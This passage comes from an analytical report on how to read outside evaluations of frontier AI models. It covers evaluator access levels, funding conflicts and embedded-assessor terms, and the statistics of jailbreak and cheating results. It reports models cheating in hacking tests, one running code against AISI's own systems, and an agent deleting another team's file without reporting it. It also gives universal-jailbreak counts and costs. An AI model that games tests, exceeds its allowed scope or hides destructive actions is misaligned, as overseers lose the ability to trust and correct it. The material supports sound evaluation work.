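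Black-box access may include a version of the model without refusals or filters. It may also include the chain of thought, which helps evaluators distinguish a model that can't do a task from one that is refusing or holding back. But without internal data, evaluators have to estimate how likely a rare answer is by sampling. Suppose a model would give a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. A black-box tester would probably not see it in 1,000 attempts. A grey-box tester who can read the probability the model assigns to each token could multiply those probabilities to calculate the chance of that exact answer. The calculation would still miss some of the risk, because the model might give the same information in many other wordings.

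Charnock and colleagues define three levels of evaluator access, based on both access to the model and information about it, such as its training data, safeguards and internal test results. The last column gives the kind of conclusion that each level would reasonably support.

| Level | What the evaluator gets | When it might be suitable | What the evaluator could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access, minimal information | A minor update, or a new model with low risk | "We found these failures", or "we found none with these methods" |
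| AL2 | Grey-box access, substantial information | A significant jump in ability | A closer estimate of what the model can do and where its safeguards are weak |
| AL3 | White-box access, comprehensive information | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the result | The best available evidence that an ability is absent, after attempts to train it into view |

Even AL3 concerns the model more than the company. An evaluator could examine all of a model's weights and not notice that the company had left its filters off on one platform, as Anthropic did for eleven months with its contractors. Somebody has to look at the company's systems and records to find that.

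Brundage and colleagues therefore grade the whole audit, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve:

| Level | Status in January 2026 | What an auditor could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The peak of current practice, and the proposed baseline for all frontier AI | A particular system has certain properties, if the information from the company is correct |
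| AAL-2 | The near-term goal for the leading companies | The company's risks as a whole look a certain way, with less reliance on its own statements |
| AAL-3 | Not yet feasible | The same, with fewer assumptions taken for granted and a wider view of the company |
| AAL-4 | Not yet feasible | The company has not deceived the auditors about anything that matters |

According to this scheme, no outside evaluator in early 2026 could rule out serious deception by the company under review. "Independent experts confirmed that the model is safe" therefore meant, at best, that they had confirmed it assuming the company had told them the truth. AAL-1 audits can still be careful and useful, but their reports should list the facts they took from the developer.

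### The European duty to use outside evaluators

Developers can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to testing it themselves. The Code allows two exceptions to the outside evaluation. A developer may skip it if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. A developer may also go without one if it searched early and couldn't find a qualified evaluator, but it must then account for the extra uncertainty.

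The second exception is sensible because the field has so few evaluators. The first is more troubling because the developer itself compares the new model with the old one. If it wrongly concludes that the new model is no more dangerous, it could skip the test most likely to correct that mistake.

Where the duty does apply, evaluators must get "appropriate" access, information and time. According to Charnock and colleagues, the Code lets this mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes", but doesn't explain what they involve. In their own interpretation, the three phrases correspond to AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively, though they expect the standards to change. If they are right, "best practice" is the least demanding, and a developer could satisfy it with black-box access and very little information. A statement that an evaluation "met the Code's access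 requirement" therefore needs to specify what access the evaluators had.

### How long the work took, and when it happened

Apollo Research and AISI each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, before its release. Charnock and colleagues describe arrangements that give evaluators anywhere from no time before release to more than 20 working days.

In a few days, a team can run tests it has already built, but it will have trouble designing new ones for an ability nobody expected, or finding out whether a strange result came from the model or a software fault. Short evaluations therefore miss dangers, and can also produce false alarms because the team has no time to repeat a surprising result.

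The timing of an evaluation matters too. Evaluators have usually received the final version of a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this kind of testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A company may also use a model internally for months before selling it. An evaluation of the final version can support a claim about the product, but not about what the model did earlier, during training or inside the company.

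Brundage and colleagues warn that an evaluation's accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as the company changes the model or the software around it. They propose that auditors state the conditions under which each audit holds, and that the audit lapse automatically when those conditions change. Few current reports have anything like an expiry date, so readers have to check whether the developer has updated the product since the evaluation.

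### Who paid

An evaluator's clearest conflict of interest is being paid by the company whose model it tests. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that developers fund some of the outside work on their own models. Much of the remaining money comes from a small number of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. The study could count only disclosed funding.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, objects to the less direct ties. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities that support evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. One of his examples is Page Hedley, who runs the standards body Guidelight and previously worked for OpenAI, a university centre and a philanthropic fund. Many of the charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has spent heavily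 on AI safety. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if BP and Shell's investors had paid for the bodies that inspect oil companies. His standard, taken from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have "materially less trust in the assessment".

By that standard, many readers would trust the assessments somewhat less. But the ties do not show which way an evaluator might lean. A former OpenAI employee may be too kind to OpenAI, while a charity that regards AI as a threat to humanity may prefer evaluators who find threats. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for such ties to effective altruism. The two biases could cancel out or apply to different questions, and a diagram of who funds whom cannot show which.

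An evaluator's record is better evidence. METR criticised the support for one of Anthropic's risk ratings, and AISI reported universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. An evaluator that had never published anything unwelcome to a developer would deserve much more suspicion. But even an evaluator with a good record has a reason to be tactful about one model if it needs access to the next. Brundage and colleagues suggest disclosure of all financial relationships, cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors, standard terms that stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor, and research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

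### Who could edit or block the report

In September 2026, after details of the Hugging Face attack came out, the heads of several frontier companies promised to give outside evaluators "employee-like" access. More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations then signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on what such evaluators would need. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

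Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives its terms in unusual detail, so it is possible to compare them with the letter:

| Condition | What the letter asks for | What Transluce agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The same as the company's own highly privileged staff, except for customers' data | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected tests and records; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
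| Money | No payment that depends on the findings | No payment at all; OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Redactions | Temporary, and only to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety | OpenAI can request them for intellectual property and "other non-public information" |
| Publication | Public release of findings and evidence | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
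| The board | Prompt and unfiltered communication | The full report goes to the board's safety committee |

The terms of Transluce's arrangement with OpenAI meet the letter's conditions on money and nearly meet those on communication with the board, but fall well short of those on access and publication. OpenAI also has to approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce writes that the arrangement "is not comparable to" employee-level access.

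The ban on publishing results about internal models could affect readers the most. Suppose Transluce found that an unreleased model deceived people far more often than the public one. The board's committee would learn of it, but the public report could not mention it. Readers therefore can't conclude anything about OpenAI's internal models from the absence of such findings in the report.

Apollo Research has a larger team and more time, with six people inside OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms of the arrangement. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI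 refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

This right to explain what is missing matters a great deal. If readers know that OpenAI withheld the evidence for one conclusion, they can discount that conclusion, but an unmarked cut would give them reason to doubt the whole report. When these reports appear, readers should probably start with the section on limits.

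Critics wanted the assessors to have more access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. She values interviews because staff "tell you what you're missing". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

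The four agreements also differ too much to share one label. METR can set its own priorities within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may be valuable, but it should not count as a fourth independent check.

A delay before publication is another form of control. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI published in September include time to fix findings before they become public. If the finding is a working jailbreak, the delay protects everyone. But if the developer fixes the fault before the report appears, the report describes a product that no longer exists, and customers who used the old one may never learn how exposed they were. Publishing the dates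 of the discovery and the fix would solve most of this problem.

### What companies do with the findings

A critical report makes the next version of a model safer only if the company acts on it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looked for signs that companies had acted on such reports. It collected 1,120 findings from 449 reports published by governments, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026. It classed 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met its criteria for significant risk.

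The paper identified no specific and proportionate company response on the public record for 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%. A response counted only if it was a particular measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, that the company had documented and explicitly linked to the finding. Governments did little better, with some policy uptake documented for 40 of the 211 findings and binding action in only one case.

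A company that fixed a fault quietly, or without crediting the people who found it, would be among the 154, so it would be wrong to quote this result as "companies ignore 86% of safety warnings". The authors could also have judged some things differently, such as what counts as proportionate. Stephen Casper, the first author, co-wrote the papers by Charnock and Brundage, so he already favoured stronger outside scrutiny.

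If a company doesn't say whether it fixed a fault that an outside evaluation found, someone deciding whether to rely on the model can't tell whether the fault is still there. The finding therefore remains relevant to later versions until the developer, or preferably the evaluator, reports a retest.

### Less biased, but less well informed

The main argument for using outside evaluators is that they protect against what OpenAI, in an account of its external testing, calls "self-confirmation". The people who built a model have spent months on it and want it to succeed, so even honest staff may stop looking for problems once the results are good enough. Outsiders have less to lose from a bad result and may think of tests the developer didn't.

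Independent evaluators also know less about a system than the engineers who built it. They arrive late, see what the company shows them and may misread what they find. An outsider's false alarm can be as wrong as a developer's false reassurance, and it will probably get more press coverage.

These weaknesses matter much less when an evaluation documents a failure than when it finds none. A jailbreak that other people can repeat works even if the evaluator had only three days and an ordinary account. If the same evaluator finds nothing, the limits on time and access are the most important facts for a reader, because they may explain the result.

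Companies and governments may still be tempted to rely on a clean result from a brief or restricted evaluation. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that evaluations move the burden of proof away from AI companies. If a model is released unless an outside evaluator finds a problem, every restriction on the evaluator makes release more likely. This is a good argument against treating a brief evaluation as permission to release a model, but a weaker one against having independent evaluations at all, since without them the public would have only the developer's tests.

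More access would help, but the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is right. Even an evaluator with full access needs a claim to test and a method for testing it. The researcher Ajeya Cotra doubts that the field has either for the risk of losing control of AI. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she writes that companies don't usually make structured claims that outsiders can cleanly verify or refute, and that nobody has settled how to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. She thinks it is premature to talk of "auditing" such risks.

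In its pilot at OpenAI, Apollo will examine four claims, including that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers and that no model has tried to do so during internal use. A single genuine attempt in the company's logs would refute the second claim. If Apollo finds none, readers will need to know how many of the logs it searched and whether its methods would have detected an attempt.

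## Moving from the models tested to all frontier models

In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported how often AI models break the rules of AISI's hacking tests. It says that "Every model we have tested for this behaviour attempted to cheat". This covers only the models tested, so concluding that all frontier models cheat requires assuming that the untested ones resemble them.

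In these tests a model has to find a "flag", a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer system, by hacking within set limits. AISI defines cheating as an action, out of scope or against the rules, that a model takes to reach its goal by a shortcut the task shouldn't permit. Common examples are searching the web for the answer and attacking a system that isn't the target. Nobody prompted the models to cheat. Calling an action cheating doesn't imply that the model intended to deceive anyone, and failed attempts also count.

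A second AI model monitored the reasoning and actions in each run. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports 475 runs per model, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of its runs. The last column below shows how many expert-level hacking tasks four of the models solved in AISI's tests, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

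| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted cheating | Expert-level tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% | 52.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% | No figure given |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% | 71.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% | 48.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% | 68.6% |

AISI treats the cheating rates as lower limits because the monitor may have missed some attempts. AISI also revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, which would make the rates too high.

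In the most serious case, the testers had mistakenly made a task impossible to solve. One model kept working on it, and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's test systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

### What five out of five can support

Suppose a share s of all frontier models cheat in tests like these, and AISI picked its five at random from a large number of them. The probability that all five cheat is s^5, which is 5% when s is about 0.55. At 95% confidence, the result would support only the claim that more than about 55% of frontier models cheat. To support a claim of more than 90%, AISI would have to test 29 models and find that all of them cheat.

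A sample of five is more informative if there are few frontier models. If there were only eight and AISI had picked five of them at random, the result would support the claim that at least six of the eight cheat.

The five models came from two companies, and models from the same company usually share much of their training. AISI thinks that a developer's training techniques substantially shape how much a model cheats. If so, the study is closer to two observations than to five, and a result that holds for two out of two developers supports only the claim that it holds for more than about 22% of developers. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades eight developers, and six of them (Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) had no model in AISI's study.

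Some evidence about other companies came in early December, when the AI security firm Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. The tracker includes a benchmark for "reward hacking", or cheating to complete ordinary tasks, with scores for 20 models. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scores run from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one run, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and didn't report the deletion.

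The lowest score is above zero, so all 20 models cheated at least once. That makes it much more plausible that every current frontier model will sometimes cheat. The scores also show that extending AISI's percentages to other companies would be unwise. AISI's range of 7.8% to 14.1% would have been a badly wrong estimate for Gemini 3.8 Flash, even allowing for the different test. According to Faisal, the seven lowest scores all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic models, so AISI's sample came from the two companies that do best on this measure.

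Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) describes covert tests that the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, ran on the four most used AI platforms in spring 2026. All four produced a feasible attack plan in under 12 hours. Choosing platforms by popularity is sensible for a claim about the products most people use, but the results don't show whether less popular platforms would also fail. GAO also gave each platform only one of two scenarios, a bomb or an attack on the electricity grid, so each might still be safe in the scenario it wasn't given.

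### How often, and how different

If a test includes enough runs, even rare failures make "every model failed" almost inevitable. A model that cheats in 1% of runs has a 99% chance of cheating at least once in 475 runs, and five such models would all do so about 96% of the time. With ten runs each, five models that cheated in 11% of runs, the average in AISI's study, would all cheat at least once only about 15% of the time. "Every model cheated" is true whether each model cheated once in 475 runs or in all of them.

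GPT-5.4's cheating rate is 6.3 percentage points above Mythos Preview's. If the runs are independent, the 95% confidence interval for that difference is 2.4 to 10.3 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. This holds after correcting for picking the largest of the ten pairwise differences among the five models. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate is 1.3 points above GPT-5.5's, with an interval of −2.9 to 5.4, so the study's results don't establish which of these two cheats more.

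Treating the runs as independent is a strong assumption, because a model can exploit the same obvious loophole every time it attempts a task. Suppose the 475 runs were five attempts at each of 95 tasks, with a correlation of 0.5 between attempts at the same task. The interval for the larger difference would widen to include zero, running from −0.5 to 13.2 points. If all the models were given the same tasks, comparing them task by task could recover some of the lost precision.

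The monitor also had less reasoning to check for some models than for others. AISI lacked full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases. If the monitor caught 90% of GPT-5.4's cheating attempts but only 50% of Mythos Preview's, the true rate for both models would be about 16% of runs. Nothing suggests that the error was this large, but the measured rates are only lower limits, so they don't establish which models cheat more often.

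AISI found no clear trend in cheating as models become more capable. The last column of the table has scores for two models from each company. In each pair, the more capable model cheated slightly less, but both differences are within sampling error. With five models, only a very strong trend would have been visible. The finding is good reason to reject a confident claim that cheating grows with ability, but it is weak evidence about what the next generation will do.

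Researchers can't learn whether the finding extends to a new model by asking the model, so they have to test it. When AISI questioned the models afterwards, they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Some had written about whether an action would be cheating before taking it.

### Two models that broke and two that held

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard*, published in the same month, reports no result that holds for every model. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tried 1,500 attacks on the main models of four companies. Software assembled 1,000 of the attacks at random from known techniques, and an experienced red-teamer put together the other 500. The attacks were meant to get the models to comply with requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least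 75% of the 72 requests in one of five subject areas.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

Two of the four models tested resisted low-effort, well-known attacks and two did not. This refutes both the claim that all frontier models resist such attacks and the claim that none do, but it gives almost no information about the proportion that do. Even if the four were a random sample, the result would be compatible with anything from about 7% to 93% of frontier models being breakable in this way.

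Results seem to carry over better from one model to the next within a company. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the previous versions of the two stronger models, also had no universal jailbreaks. But a new version can improve in one area and not in others. Ten of the expert attacks were universal for biology on Grok 4.3 and none were on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did about as badly or worse in the other four areas.

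The dollar figures assume an attacker who has FAR.AI's software, and they include what the developer charges per request, so a model that is expensive to use will look harder to break. For the two stronger models, an attacker using this method would probably have to spend at least $14,000, if a universal jailbreak exists at all. "That is not a certificate of safety", FAR.AI writes in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

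The software can produce more than 100 million different attacks. By the rule of three, finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 random attempts is compatible with about 0.3% of all possible attacks working, or about 300,000 attacks. The AI grader also missed 23.6% of the successes that human reviewers identified. If that rate held for an attack that worked on 90% of requests, the attack would score about 69% and not count as universal. Timm and colleagues argue that these errors don't affect the comparison between models. However, they could measure the miss rate only on Grok and Gemini. The 200 answers they checked from earlier Claude and GPT models contained no successes, which is a good sign for those models but leaves the grader's miss rate on them unknown.

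The most important limit is that Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies. AISI's red team uses such attacks, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) stated that the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. All those systems are now old, but AISI also found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. Both results can be true of one model because FAR.AI tried only 1,500 fixed attacks.

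AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, but the effort needed to find one is more informative. Its experts needed 10 minutes to break one system and more than seven hours to break another released six months later. The finding that every system could be broken does not reflect that improvement.

### When two scores can be compared

An attack success rate depends on the attacks as well as on the model. Two rates are comparable only if the testers used the same requests, number of tries and definition of success, and either the same attacks or the same amount of effort. The models also have to be in equivalent configurations, and the grader has to make similar errors on each. The industry consortium MLCommons uses identical graders and grade bands in its jailbreak benchmark for this reason.

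FAR.AI's comparison meets most of these conditions, since all four models faced the same attacks. Some settings differed. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a much lower limit on answer length than the others, but Timm and colleagues found answers that may have been cut off in fewer than 0.1% of cases.

Comparing numbers from different tests is much riskier, even when one organisation runs both. Gray Swan gives GPT-6.2 Astra a 1.4% chance of breaking within one attempt on its chemical weapons benchmark, while GPT-6.1 Terra broke in 0.3% of attempts in Gray Swan's public contest in November 2026. These figures don't show that Terra is harder to break, because the contest's attackers were 4,508 members of the public, and only about a quarter of them managed to break any model. Comparisons within the contest are more reasonable. Among its 24 ranked models, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged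 from 0.3% for Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

Comparing rates over different numbers of tries can also reverse the ranking of two models. On the chemical benchmark, the one-try rate is 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for Astra. If each try were independent, Astra's rate would be about 13% over ten tries. A reader who compared that with Neon's one-try rate would wrongly conclude that Neon is safer.

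Differences between scores can mislead in the same way. MLCommons reports a "resilience gap", which is how much a system's rate of acceptable answers falls under attack. Suppose one model gives unacceptable answers to 20% of requests normally and 22% under attack, while another goes from 1% to 10%. The first has the smaller gap, 2 points against 9, but it gives unacceptable answers more often in both conditions. Readers therefore need the two underlying rates as well as the gap.

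Rankings are even harder to compare, because they may reward different behaviour. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched a Safety Index in early December. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) explains that the index combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones, giving more weight to the refusals. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on Gray Swan's misuse benchmarks but lose points on this index.

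An invented example shows how the orders could differ:

| | Refuses harmful requests | Answers harmless requests | Rank by refusals | Rank by index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 99% | 60% | 1 | 2 (86 points) |
| Model Y | 95% | 90% | 2 | 1 (93 points) |

This index counts refusals twice as heavily as harmless answers. The two organisations could disagree in this way without either making a mistake. A government worried about chemical weapons might reasonably prefer Model X, and a school might prefer Model Y.

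The two projects also cover different harms, so their rankings may not agree overall. The first version of the Artificial Analysis index concentrates on requests that almost everyone would condemn. It leaves out manipulation and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), while Gray Swan has benchmarks for sycophancy and "dark patterns", or manipulative design. If the rankings do agree on some models, they are only partly independent evidence, because Artificial Analysis lists Gray Swan as a launch partner.

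Gray Swan's own results are more consistent. GPT-6.2 Astra does better than GPT-6.2 Sol, and both do better than Gemini 4 Neon, on each of the chemical, biological and reward-hacking benchmarks. FAR.AI also found OpenAI's model more robust than Google's, though it tested earlier versions of both. These results reasonably support the narrow claim that OpenAI's recent safeguards have been harder to get past than Google's. They are not enough to show that OpenAI's models are safer overall, because that claim also covers harms that neither group tested.

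### Is AI only as safe as its weakest model?

FAR.AI's announcement has the subtitle "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model". *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that an attacker whom one model refuses will probably try others. If the attacker can use any model and needs help from only one, the cost of an attack is the lowest cost among the models capable of the job.

FAR.AI estimates that the lowest cost of breaking a model is $58, for Grok 4.5. If only Google made Gemini as hard to break as Claude, an attacker could still use Grok at that cost. If only xAI made Grok that hard to break, the lowest cost would rise to $278, the estimate for Gemini. It would exceed $14,000 only if both companies made these improvements and no other suitable model were available.

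DeepSeek-V4-Pro may be such a model. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found in May that attackers with little skill got past its safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every subject tested. These percentages aren't comparable with the leaderboard's counts of universal jailbreaks.

This argument depends heavily on the condition "good enough for the job". Timm and colleagues checked that the answers were specific and relevant, but not that they were accurate or how much they would help. A jailbreak is worthless if the model then gives wrong instructions. For simple harms such as writing a fraudulent email, an old model is good enough, so stronger safeguards on the newest models make little difference. For finding unknown flaws in well-defended software, only a few models may be good enough, and the risk depends on which of those has the weakest safeguards.

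Protecting the best models can be worthwhile even when others are easy to break. AISI argued in 2025 that strong defences on the most capable and most widely used systems delay dangerous abilities from becoming cheap and easy to get, which gives defenders time to fix software or prepare in other ways. AISI estimated at the time that closed models led open ones by four to eight months. The weakest-model argument is therefore too pessimistic about new abilities, though it holds for those that many models already have.

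The weakest model is a poor guide to risk when nobody is choosing a model to attack. A hospital that uses only Claude is not at risk from Grok cheating on its tasks, and a distressed teenager doesn't look for the chatbot that gives the worst advice. For failures in ordinary use, the average failure rate weighted by each model's use is more relevant. Suppose 90% of tasks go to a model that fails on 0.1% of them, and 10% go to one that fails on 5%. The overall failure rate is 0.59%, and the weaker model causes about 85% of the failures. Improving that model should be the priority, but people who use only the other one face a failure rate of 0.1%.

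Some accidents can harm people who never chose to use any model, as happened to Hugging Face. If losing control of any one model could be a disaster for everyone, each model adds to the total risk. If five models each had an independent 1% chance of causing such a disaster in a year, the chance that at least one would do so is about 4.9%. The weakest-model argument considers only the worst model, so it would underestimate this risk at 1%. Making even the safest model safer would reduce the total risk of accidents, but it would not stop an attacker who could use another model.

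### Open-weight models and untested companies

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can download and run them. Users can switch off any filters, and the developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. Whitehead (2026) reports in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that open-weight models did worst in Gray Swan's tests. In 2025, AISI's experts needed about 20 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for an open-weight model, compared with five hours for a well-defended closed one.

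A claim about an open-weight model's safety has to specify who is running the model. Artificial Analysis tests open-weight models on its own machines without safety filters, and closed models through their developers' services. That is the right comparison for someone who wants to know what a determined attacker could get, but it may understate how safe an open-weight model is for a company that buys it from a host with good filters.

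Open weights also affect whether companies can make the weakest model harder to attack over time. xAI could strengthen Grok's safeguards next month and so make the easiest attack harder. But if an open-weight model is good enough for some harmful task, misusing it for that task stays easy, whatever other companies do afterwards. The claim that all frontier models on sale are well protected could then be true and still provide little reassurance about that task.

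Official testing also has gaps. CAISI's agreements to test models before release are with the major AI laboratories and cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy. Other companies and other harms get less attention, so a developer may have no published failures because its models haven't been tested.

The most reliable way to reach a conclusion about all frontier models is to list those available on a given date and test every one. Gray Swan's existing results for 54 models on its chemical and biological benchmarks suggest this is realistic. If every model on the list fails, the claim that all of them fail requires no statistical inference from some models to others. If any models on the list are untested, the report should name them and limit its conclusion to the rest.

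## Interpreting results that disagree

Two tests of the same model can give very different results even when neither tester made a mistake. The testers may have used different products that share a name, or measured different abilities. One may have relied on an indicator that no longer reflects the behaviour it was meant to measure. Chance or error could also explain the difference, but they are hard to judge before ruling out the other explanations.

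### One chatbot, two ways to reach it

Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had a research firm ask seven chatbots common voter questions, worded exactly as in Google's autocomplete suggestions. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that, in an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Microsoft Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. If the sample had equally many answers from each chatbot, the other four averaged about 7%. A Claude user who relied on the overall figure would underestimate its error rate by more than half.

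Anthropic objected that IFPG had done part of the research through an API, the interface developers use to build on a model, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. IFPG replied that it had checked Claude's API answers against its web answers and found them comparable. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) relays this exchange from an NPR report.

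The objection is reasonable, because a chat service adds its own instructions and tools to the model. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* reports that two companies had already raised it to explain poor results in an earlier election test. Anthropic said at the time that its election safeguards would reach the Claude chatbot first, and that it hoped to improve the API version later.

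The strength of IFPG's reply to the objection depends on how many answers IFPG compared. Suppose Claude's true error rate were 33% through the API and 20% on the website. With 100 answers from each, a standard significance test would miss that difference about 43% of the time, and the testers could in good faith call the results comparable. Still, IFPG made a comparison, while Anthropic said only that safeguards "may" have been missing, so the reply shifts the burden of proof somewhat toward Anthropic. Testers can best answer such an objection by publishing the API and website answers to the same questions, collected on the same days. The API result would still matter to anyone building a voter information service on Claude, whatever the website answers showed.

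OpenAI made a different objection, to NPR's own test of five chatbots. Posing as invented voters, NPR's reporters asked the chatbots whom to vote for, and all five declined at first. When the reporters pressed them, for example by claiming to be in a hurry, four of the five gave lists of candidates to some of these voters. OpenAI said the experiment did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. That may well be true, but it bears on how often the failure happens and does not refute NPR's finding that it can happen.

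Failure rates in other studies of chatbots and elections ranged from 6% to 90%, largely because the studies counted different things as failures. ISD, a think tank that studies disinformation, gives separate figures for inaccurate, outdated and incomplete answers in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a Forum AI study of four chatbots.

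| Study | What counted as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| ISD | Inaccurate | 6% |
| ISD | Inaccurate or outdated | 12% |
| IFPG | Outdated or inaccurate on a stated fact | 13.9% |
| ISD | Inaccurate, outdated, incomplete or unclear | 29% |
| Forum AI | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| Forum AI | Failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 90% |

ISD and IFPG define "could mislead a voter" differently. ISD counted all inaccurate or outdated answers, which made up 12% of the total. IFPG counted only errors that might make someone miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step, which came to 5.9%. These definitions explain only part of the disagreement, because Forum AI also asked broader questions and tested a different set of products, six months before the election.

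### Finding flaws and exploiting them

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described a leap in both finding software vulnerabilities and working out how to exploit them. Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of hacking benchmarks. Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, examined the public evidence for each skill separately in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

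Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index of how well models exploit known flaws. On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5). The sceptics read their evidence correctly, but some of the benchmark results they cited came from an early version of Mythos Preview, which really was close to GPT-5.5. Anthropic's partners received a much stronger version in April. On several of the benchmarks, both models also scored close to the maximum, so the scores could not show how far apart the models were. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* likewise reported the clearest gains in long simulated attacks, which had been harder for earlier models.

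The evidence about finding flaws is much less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of newly recorded severe vulnerabilities was 2.42 times the 2025 average in April and 3.62 times the average in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search their software. An older model could have produced the May increase if the organisations had searched 3.62 times as hard and the number of flaws found grew in proportion to the effort.

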